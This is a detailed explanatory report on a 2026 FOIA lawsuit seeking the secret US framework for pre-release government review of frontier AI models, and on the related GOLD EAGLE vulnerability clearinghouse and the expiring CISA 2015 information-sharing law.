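# The 2026 lawsuit over the undisclosed US framework for reviewing AI models, and the concern that it could hide corruption

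## The lawsuit and the disclosure law behind it

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit in Washington, filed *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 1:26-cv-03064) in the federal district court there on September 1, 2026. It seeks the rules the Trump administration uses to review advanced AI models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) before their developers release them. The administration describes this framework as voluntary and has not published it. The suit relies on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency withholds them without a lawful ground. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found. A week later, the news site Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons (*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release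 Review Framework*, 2026).

Neither of the suit's two counts alleges corruption, and a win for the plaintiff would not establish any. The concern appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) as a reason for wanting the records. The group argues that the public cannot tell whether some parties get special access to AI models through "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria". The headline of TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* goes further, suggesting that the administration could be using the framework "to hide AI manipulation and corruption", but the article itself describes an ordinary disclosure suit. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* does too, reporting that the group accuses the administration of failing to hand over information.

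### What the plaintiff wants the court to order

Both counts concern how four federal agencies handled a request for records. In Count I, the group alleges that the agencies failed to grant expedited processing, which moves a FOIA request ahead of the queue when the requester has shown a compelling need. In Count II, it alleges that they failed to produce the records.

Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to expedite the request, waive their fees, and show by September 15 that they had searched properly. It also asked that the agencies hand over, by September 30, every record or part of a record that the law does not let them withhold, with a list explaining whatever they withheld. Finally, it asked the court to bar the agencies from improperly withholding records and to award the group its legal costs.

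If Protect Democracy won on every point, outsiders could read how the government reviews AI models, but the government would not have to change its framework.

A lawsuit seldom produces anything within 30 days, so the group filed Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) along with the complaint. A preliminary injunction is a court order that a judge makes before deciding the merits of a case, to prevent harm that nobody could undo later. The draft order attached to the motion has the same two September dates. The group's lawyers concede in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that such injunctions are not common in FOIA cases, but they list several that judges have granted.

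### The parties

Protect Democracy describes itself as a nonpartisan organization working to prevent American democracy from declining into a more authoritarian form of government. It conducts research, publishes and litigates, and its AI for Democracy Action Lab program works on AI policy. Two of its own lawyers and the law firm Kaplan Johnson Abate & Bird, of Louisville, Kentucky, represent it in the lawsuit.

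Protect Democracy is also an opponent of this administration. On its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group writes that the administration should not have "the blind trust of the American people". Its descriptions of the framework are a litigant's and may be one-sided. Its politics don't affect its right to the records, though, because FOIA applies equally to an administration's supporters and opponents.

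The four defendants are:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that coordinates national policy on cybersecurity. It comes first in the case's title.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that coordinates science and technology policy.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, which in June 2026 had used its powers to make the AI developer Anthropic suspend two models.
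- The Treasury Department, which leads the creation of a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### Why some White House offices must answer requests

FOIA applies to "agencies". The Treasury and BIS clearly qualify. ONCD and OSTP are less obvious cases because both belong to the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices around the president, and FOIA doesn't cover some of those offices.

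The Justice Department's *Whether the Office of Administration Is an "Agency"* (2007) traces the history of the definition of "agency." Congress rewrote the definition in 1974 and expressly included the Executive Office of the President. But in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the Supreme Court relied on the record of what Congress had intended and excluded the president's immediate personal staff and any unit whose sole function is to advise and assist the president. That exclusion covers the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work. *Applicability of the Freedom of Information Act to the White House Office*, a government memo posted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reaches the same conclusion about that office's components.

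For everything in between, the federal appeals court in Washington asks whether the unit has "substantial independent authority". It looks at how closely the unit works with the president, whether it has its own structure, and what power the president or Congress has given it. The last factor usually decides the matter. The National Security Council had more than 150 staff and clear lines of command, but the court held in 1996 that it was not an agency because it works so closely under the president and had no significant authority of its own. The Justice Department concluded in 2007 that the Office of Administration, which handles White House services such as payroll, computers and mail, was also not an agency, because it only provides support. The appeals court agreed in 2009, in an opinion by Judge Griffith.

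Precedent strongly supports treating OSTP as an agency. In 1971, the court held that OSTP's predecessor, the Office of Science and Technology, was an agency because it had the power to evaluate the research programs of other parts of government.

ONCD is a newer office, and the argument that FOIA covers it is a little less settled. Protect Democracy points to the statute that created ONCD and to the FOIA rules that ONCD proposed in March 2026. The statute is the better evidence because, according to the Justice Department opinion, a White House unit is more likely to act independently of the president if Congress gave it duties. An office's own rules count for less because the court gave no weight to the fact that the National Security Council had once called itself an agency.

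In practice, ONCD behaves like an agency. It takes FOIA requests, publishes figures on its caseload, and answered this request by claiming exemptions from FOIA. Before Protect Democracy sued ONCD as an agency, the conservative group America First Legal had done the same, filing a FOIA case against its director, Sean Cairncross, in February 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026). By contrast, the DOGE Service, the administration's cost-cutting unit, would produce no records because it contends that it is not an agency, according to American Oversight's *Joint Status Report* from another FOIA case.

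The Office of the National Cyber Director states on its *FOIA and Legal* page that it does not process requests for the White House Office. Even if Protect Democracy won, it would therefore not obtain papers about how the framework came about that only the president's closest aides hold.

### How a request works

Any person, including a company or association, may make a FOIA request, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains. The request must be in writing and describe the records well enough for agency staff to find them. The law covers only records that exist, and ONCD's proposed rules, in the Federal Register (2026), state that the office need not create a record to satisfy a request. If officials cleared one company for early access to a model and turned another away without recording why, FOIA would not require them to explain.

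Protect Democracy sent substantively identical requests to all four agencies on August 7, 2026. From there two clocks run.

The longer deadline gives the agency 20 working days to decide whether it will release the records. The agency can take extra time in unusual circumstances, such as when it has to consult another agency. Agencies often miss the deadline. The Department of Education, for example, took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request, according to Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute). *Appendix B (The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report)* (2026), from the federal FOIA ombudsman's office (OGIS), found that 25 large departments and agencies lost 16 percent of their full-time FOIA staff between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while their backlogs grew by 27 percent.

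ONCD also had a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and it processed 110 that quarter (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). At that pace, clearing the backlog alone would take about four months, long enough to delay an August request past September 30.

A requester who wants a request handled ahead of others can ask for expedited processing, and the agency has 10 calendar days to decide. The requester must show a compelling need. Either delay could endanger someone's life or physical safety, or the requester mainly works to inform the public and there is some urgency to inform it about what the government is doing. Protect Democracy relies on the second ground. Expedited processing affects only the order in which an agency takes up requests, and doesn't entitle anyone to a record the agency could otherwise withhold.

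These deadlines explain why the suit's first count concerns expedited processing. By September 1, the 10 days for deciding whether to expedite had run out for ONCD, BIS and the Treasury. The 20 working days for responding to the request itself ran until September 4 by Protect Democracy's own count, and for OSTP, which had asked the group to resend its request, they had started only on August 25. Count II, the complaint about missing records, was therefore premature when the group filed it. Count I was timely against at least ONCD, BIS and the Treasury, because FOIA lets a requester sue over an agency's refusal to expedite, or its failure to answer a request to expedite, while the records request is pending.

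### What an agency may keep back, and how it must justify it

FOIA has nine exemptions, each a ground on which an agency may withhold a record. Four of them matter in this case:

| Exemption | What it protects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information |
| 3 | Information that another statute requires or allows the agency to keep secret |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
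| 5 | Privileged internal material, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision |

Even when a record falls under one of these exemptions, an agency may withhold information in it only if release would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if some law forbids release. Protect Democracy reminded the agencies of this in its request letters, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026).

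The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If two paragraphs of a seven-page document are exempt, for example, it has to black those out and release the rest. An agency that withholds a whole document is in effect claiming that redaction would leave nothing worth releasing.

This means the requester has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. The appeals court in Washington addressed the problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) by requiring what lawyers now call a *Vaughn* index, a list in which the agency describes each withheld record, states the exemption it claims and gives its reasons. A useful entry gives the document's type, date and length without revealing its contents. A requester can often use the index to spot a weak claim, for example when an agency calls a document a draft even though officials have already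 put it into effect, or uses a single sentence to justify withholding dozens of different records.

If the requester still objects, a federal judge decides. The statute requires the agency to prove that an exemption covers the records Protect Democracy requested. The judge considers the question afresh, rather than only checking whether the agency's answer was reasonable, and may read the disputed records in private. If the agency fails to prove its case, the court can order it to produce what it improperly withheld (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

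## The government review of new AI models

The rules Protect Democracy wants belong to a review process that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The order is public, but the framework that officials then wrote is not, and most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended briefings and talked to reporters. Outsiders can also look at how the government acted in June, before the framework existed, when officials intervened over new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the suspicion about the framework dates from those few weeks.

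### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed the order on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is about protecting computer systems from attack. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to build a review process in consultation with other offices.

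Section 3(a), which deals with which models the review covers, required officials to develop a classified set of tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model.

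The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency, when Trump could have chosen a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already allowed it to access their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order gives NIST a consulting role in the overall process, but does not name it among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

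Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask whether its next model will be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials. Nobody outside the process can check whether two companies with similar models got the same answer.

Section 3(b) calls for the framework itself, which officials had to design together with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

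- ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organizations that will get the model early.

The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If a bank or power company can use a powerful model before criminals can, it has time to find and fix its weaknesses. The order does not list the trusted partners or give criteria for choosing them. An earlier passage directs officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it does not call those organizations trusted partners.

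The order places the 30 days before the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe them less specifically, as a period before the model's release. On a literal reading, the government's 30 days come first, then the partners' stage, then public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An earlier draft would have created a mandatory 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate models, The Next Web reported. Trump rejected that draft on May 21, saying it "could dull America's edge on AI technology," and called off the signing ceremony.

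However, the disclaimer limits only how officials may read section 3. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the authority agencies already hold by law, so BIS kept all its powers over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that thought the reviewers had treated it unfairly could not sue based on the order alone.

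### What the government did in June

BIS used those export powers ten days after Trump signed the order. On June 12 it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led to a worldwide suspension of both models. According to Protect Democracy, the agency had not previously used this authority to control access to a model. The group's brief takes its account of the directive from another company's complaint against the government, *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, and from an article on the legal site Lawfare. The 90-minute deadline therefore comes from people arguing a case, though several independent commentators describe the suspension.

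The directive barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations. In theory, American citizens could have kept using them, but Anthropic would have struggled to sort users all over the world by nationality in an hour and a half, which probably explains why everyone lost access.

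The models became available again in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a set of "trusted partner" organizations that nobody has publicly identified. BIS lifted the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days. The government was therefore deciding who could be a trusted partner more than a month before it finished the framework that was supposed to govern that choice.

On June 26, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview, although it had planned an open launch. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company attributed the change to a government request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" on social media. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said that it did not want such government control over access to become the norm, but that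 complying was the best way to reach a wider release.

It is not clear how much say the government had over who took part. RANE and Protect Democracy's brief both describe the participants as vetted by federal officials. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each name or that they just received a list.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became publicly available the next day, as Coleman (2026) noted in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. The limited stage had lasted 13 days.

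The two cases differ legally because Anthropic received an order under export controls, while OpenAI received a request. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

Neither company could consult published rules. In mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House opposed regulation in general while intervening with particular companies. By early July, the government was negotiating voluntary standards with developers. The talks covered benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and who could have access to them in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

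### The framework is finished but stays private

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the administration comments on a draft. On Monday, August 3, an unnamed White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline. The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also cited confirmation from a White House official but gave no details.

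Observers had expected to see the framework because the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. The official told Axios that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The remark is not quite a statement that the framework is unclassified, but it would be an odd thing to say about a classified document. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's lawyers quote the remark in their brief and argue that the document "appears to be unclassified", partly because officials had shown it to private companies.

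Officials briefed the industry at the White House the next day. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Coleman. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff also took part in the day's meetings, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that only participating companies would get the details. The White House declined to comment. The order does not require the framework to be published.

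Most of what is known about the contents comes from several people who had been briefed on those meetings and spoke to the news site for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described the following terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- Open models, which anyone can download, study and modify, are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
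- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

At the meetings, officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the versions they would release.

These reports agree with one another, but in places they add to the order or seem to conflict with it. The order has no exception for open models. Its classified tests measure cyber capabilities, while the reported definition refers to national security risks in general, which could include help with biological weapons. If the reports are right, officials may have widened the review beyond the subject Trump gave them, or they may only have described the same subject loosely, and the framework's text would show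 which.

The rule about employees is harder to interpret because Axios did not specify whose employees would have limited access. Protect Democracy's brief takes them to be the company's own staff. If that is right, a developer's engineers might have to stop most of their work on a model for a month. But the order provides for "insider-risk" requirements when the government gets access to a model, which suggests precautions against leaks by government personnel.

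The exception for open models may not last. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026). Extending it to foreign models would be difficult. The framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and Chinese developers have no such motive.

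### What had changed by December

Officials had also told AI firms that they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early October, Democrats were pressing the White House for answers, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. At the end of October, the government withheld the records it had found in response to Protect Democracy's request.

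Outsiders were asking much the same questions in October as in August. On August 5, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) opened *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by asking what makes a model count as covered. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article published on October 13, Adam Conner (2026) listed that question as still unanswered, along with who had access to the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

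The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Later that month, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a task force under Jay Clayton as shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. The proposal in that article came from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and did not change government rules. As of early December, there was no public sign that officials had amended the framework or extended it to open models.

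### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company called Alder is about to finish a powerful closed model and decides to take part in the review. The table shows the steps the model would go through. "Order" marks steps in the text of Executive Order 14409, and "reporting" marks steps that unnamed people described to journalists. The sequence is partly a reconstruction, because no public document describes the whole process.

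| Step | Basis | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alder asks the government whether its model is covered. | Order | What information Alder has to provide |
| 2. Officials compare the model's cyber capabilities with the secret threshold. | Order | The tests and the threshold, and whether officials test the model themselves or rely on Alder's results |
| 3. Alder gives the government access for up to 30 days. | Order | Whether the time spent on step 2 counts towards the 30 days |
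| 4. The version Alder provides is close to the one it plans to release. | Reporting | Whether Alder has to return if it changes the model later |
| 5. The model stays in a high-security environment, with logs of who uses it. | Reporting | Who runs the environment and who checks the logs |
| 6. Officials from several offices review the model. | Reporting | Which offices, what they look for, and who decides if they disagree |
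| 7. The officials tell Alder what they concluded. | Unknown | Whether they reach a formal conclusion at all, and whether they can ask for changes or a delay |
| 8. Alder and the government choose trusted partners, which get the model early. | Order | The criteria, the names, and how long this stage lasts |
| 9. Alder releases the model to the public. | Order, which disclaims any permit requirement | What officials would do if they objected |

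When the public gets a new model depends heavily on the missing details. If Alder gave the government access on October 1 and the review used all 30 days, the trusted partners could have the model on October 31. If their stage then lasted 13 days, as OpenAI's preview did in the summer, the public would get the model on November 13, about six weeks after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partners' stage, so it could run longer.

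Step 7 is the most important gap because neither the order nor the reporting shows whether the review ends with private advice or with approval or rejection.

Alder could also stay out, since the order contains no penalty for a developer that releases a model without asking anyone. If Alder's model were less advanced, it might not be covered at all. The people who spoke to Axios expected many companies with weaker systems to fall outside the framework. Semafor reported that some people in the industry worried that firms that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

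### Is the review really voluntary?

The administration says the framework is voluntary. A White House official called it a "voluntary framework" in August, and the order's disclaimer rules out reading section 3 as making it compulsory. Trump's rejection in May of the 90-day draft, which would have created a mandatory system, supports this account. In the order's opening section, he also writes that the United States leads in AI because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation."

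Conner, vice president for technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues in an article there that the result is a licensing system in practice. He concedes that no single government action created one, but argues that the actions together amount to one because the government now sets the standard for the most advanced models, helps decide who gets them early, and has a say in when the public does. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as the threat behind this system. After June 12, he argues, every developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the administration, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary "in name only".

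People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors innovation, argues that the order really created an involuntary preapproval system, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating, behind closed doors, a "de facto licensing regime" that would likely be more burdensome than anything under President Biden.

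The critics disagree about what should happen instead. Thierer objects to the burden and the arbitrariness. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants public, enforceable rules on advanced AI, and complained that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work", as Fortune (2026) reported. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. So some of those who object to licensing still want the government to have some control over AI. Conner also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

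According to an analysis in Just Security, the government could not lawfully impose a licensing requirement without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. Courts would quickly block any attempt. On this view, the framework has to be voluntary because the president has no power to make it mandatory. This argument supports the administration's side, though it was not written as a defense.

That argument is persuasive about a formal permit system but does not fully answer Conner. The directive to Anthropic rested on export-control law rather than the order, so the lack of a statute did not prevent it. A request such as the one OpenAI received also gives a court very little to review, because if the company agrees to wait, there may be no order to challenge.

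An informal system can also be worse for a developer than a formal one, because a company applying for a formal license can read the conditions beforehand and appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June directive a day later as arbitrary licensing imposed only after the fact. It also noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the objection was to how officials had used the power.

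The events of June strongly support the critics. The government ordered one leading developer to cut off foreign users. It also asked OpenAI to hold back the launch of GPT-5.6, then gave the company what the press called a green light. For that model at least, this was close to approval before release. OpenAI's public reluctance makes it hard to believe that it would have held back the launch without being asked.

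Their case about the framework is weaker because it lacks evidence. Both interventions came before the framework was finished, and part of its purpose may have been to replace such improvisation with something more predictable. The framework also leaves out open models, and probably most smaller developers, so it is narrower than the word "licensing" suggests. Nobody outside the process has shown that officials have punished a company since August for declining to take part, or that they have stopped a release at the end of a review. But the terms and the participants are secret, so outsiders would have little chance of finding out if they had.

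The order therefore makes review voluntary, but it is doubtful that a leading developer can safely refuse. Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends largely on what happens when a company declines a review or the reviewers reject a model. The framework's text, the first item in Protect Democracy's request, may contain the answer.

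## The cybersecurity clearinghouse and the law it depends on

Half of Protect Democracy's request concerns GOLD EAGLE, a second program that came out of Executive Order 14409. It is a clearinghouse through which companies and government agencies pool reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use to break into a system) and arrange fixes. Unlike the review framework, it has a public description, but one with little detail. The White House has not said which companies take part, what terms they accepted, or which law allows the program. GOLD EAGLE also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which keeps expiring.

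### What the order asked for

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to join. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect government and private networks. The White House text lists three jobs:

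- coordinating the search for flaws, so that several teams don't scan the same software;
- finding flaws and confirming that they are real;
- deciding which to fix first, and getting the patches to the people who need them.

AI has made all three jobs more urgent because the newest models can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. Many open-source programs, which anyone can use and modify for free, depend on volunteers who already struggle to keep up.

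The administration announced the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse on July 14 in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative* (White House, 2026). According to the announcement, the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. The announcement named the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which contains the cybersecurity agency. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, which covered the officials' press call, placed the program in the Treasury, with the other departments supporting it. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. A month later, the cybersecurity agency said it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

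### From a reported flaw to a patch

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan its systems and finds a flaw in an open-source program that thousands of other companies use. Officials and the organizations involved have described roughly these steps:

1. The bank reports the flaw through VINCE, an online platform run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. Automated tools, some of them using AI, check whether the flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it, and how serious it is.
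3. The report goes to the institute's coordination center, CERT/CC. Its analysts can contact the program's maintainers privately, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.
4. A team of government and industry engineers decides how urgent the flaw is and works on the repair.
5. The clearinghouse sends the patch, or advice on limiting the danger, to the companies and agencies that use the program.

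Officials have not explained how the engineers in step 4 divide the work with the analysts in step 3. In July, administrators were still building a way to distribute the information in step 5 without leaking it. A leak could be serious because attackers could use a list of unrepaired flaws to break into the affected systems.

The clearinghouse can also look for flaws itself. A senior White House official said it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

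It is unclear how much of this is new. In July, officials presented VINCE as a platform they had developed for the clearinghouse. The cybersecurity agency's August guidance instead describes VINCE as the agency's regular channel for reporting flaws, and GOLD EAGLE as a capability that helps process AI-generated reports submitted there. The law firm Wiley Rein explains the guidance in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). If the guidance is complete, GOLD EAGLE is closer to an upgrade of an existing service than to the "new operational model for cyber defense" that the White House announced. This matters legally because an agency needs less new authority to improve its software than to set up a new body.

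### What the White House did not disclose

The announcement credits "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" without naming any. SC Media reported that Anthropic was likely to take part. The names matter because a participant might learn about a dangerous flaw in widely used software before its competitors do.

Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse coordinates repairs rather than ordering companies to make them. The public also doesn't know what participants must share, what they receive in return, or whether they must keep what they learn confidential. The administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data either.

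The announcement's only statement about the program's legal authority is that it uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The announcement does not name those authorities.

### Doubts about money and management

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, asked security experts about the program, and several doubted that it had enough staff. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts for a program of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months before anyone read them.

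The budget documents partly support this worry. The order makes all its programs "subject to the availability of appropriations" and provides no money itself. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027. The agencies may have found money elsewhere in their budgets, but they have not publicly explained how they are paying for the clearinghouse.

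Putting the Treasury in charge also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice. Moussouris objected that software makers and researchers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with the cybersecurity agency, while the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the mission. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given the cybersecurity agency the job of raising awareness about vulnerabilities, and that the administration then cut the agency back. He would rather rebuild it.

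Other objections would apply whoever was in charge. Researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever software they choose and reporting flaws directly to its makers, so the clearinghouse can coordinate only the people who join. It also uses VINCE to collect information about unrepaired flaws, which makes VINCE an attractive target for hackers.

Some of the same experts saw a use for the clearinghouse. Moussouris thought one that removed false and duplicate reports, then sent fixes to everyone affected, would have "real value if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, said the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government also knows things that private companies may not, such as which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

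The experts were judging a program that was a month old and had published very little about itself. Some also had a commercial interest, since Chainguard had created its own coordination project and Corridor sells security for AI-written code. The concern about staffing is the most convincing because the whole process depends on CERT/CC's analysts, and faster intake won't help if they can't keep up with the reports.

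### What CISA 2015 gives a company

At the July launch, a senior White House official told reporters that CISA 2015 made GOLD EAGLE possible. The official said that without the law's renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged." The law is separate from the cybersecurity agency with the same initials.

The bank in the example might hesitate to report a flaw because the report could reveal weaknesses in the bank's own systems or a supplier's product. Its lawyers might also worry about lawsuits, or about what a regulator would do with the information. CISA 2015 reduces those risks when a company shares information about cyber threats with the government or other companies. The table shows how the main protections, as described by Wiley Rein, apply to the bank.

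| Protection | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|
| Liability | It has a defense against lawsuits over sharing threat information, monitoring its network and using defensive measures, if it follows the law's rules. |
| Antitrust | It can work with competing banks on cybersecurity without facing a collusion case for doing so. |
| Confidentiality | The law limits who else can see what it shared, and includes a ban on disclosure that bears on Protect Democracy's request. |
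| Regulation | Regulators face limits on using what it shared to take action against it. |

These protections cover sharing information and defending against attacks, but not liability for the flaw itself. If the bank left a known flaw unfixed and criminals used it to steal customers' savings, reporting the flaw to GOLD EAGLE would not by itself prevent the customers from suing.

The protections may not cover everything GOLD EAGLE does. The law predates modern AI models and does not specifically mention AI. Wiley Rein advises companies that are unsure of their coverage to consult lawyers, and suggests that GOLD EAGLE's participation terms might fill gaps. Since the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they do. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but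 he would still like Congress to update them.

### Why the protections are not authority to run a clearinghouse

CISA 2015 sets out what companies can safely share. Whether the Treasury may set up a clearinghouse, spend money on it and choose who joins is a separate question. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that the law's protections "are not a grant of authority to establish or operate the clearinghouse". The official's remark that the law makes GOLD EAGLE possible therefore explains why companies would join, but not where the agencies get their power.

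The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that the program is unlawful. GOLD EAGLE imposes no requirements, so it needs less legal support than a licensing system would. The cybersecurity agency already handled vulnerability reports through VINCE, and its existing powers probably cover much of the work. The legal basis for the Treasury's leading role is less clear. A legal memo or an agreement between the agencies could settle that question, and Protect Democracy asked for records that identify the legal authority.

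GOLD EAGLE therefore would not automatically close if CISA 2015 expired. The agencies could still receive reports, but companies would take a greater legal risk by sending them. It is uncertain how many would stop. The official was urging Congress to renew the law, so had a reason to make the danger sound serious. Daniel said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during a year without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting. His experience is only a partial guide because short-term extensions kept the law in force for most of that year. The uncertainty may also do more harm to a new program that needs companies to sign up than to an established group like his.

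### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years. The law first lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began, and remained expired for about six weeks. Congress then extended it twice, the second time until September 30, 2026, as Protect Democracy recounts in its brief.

The brief mentions only that one gap, but *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two, and *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) also refers to "lapses" in the plural. A second gap would most likely have fallen between the two extensions.

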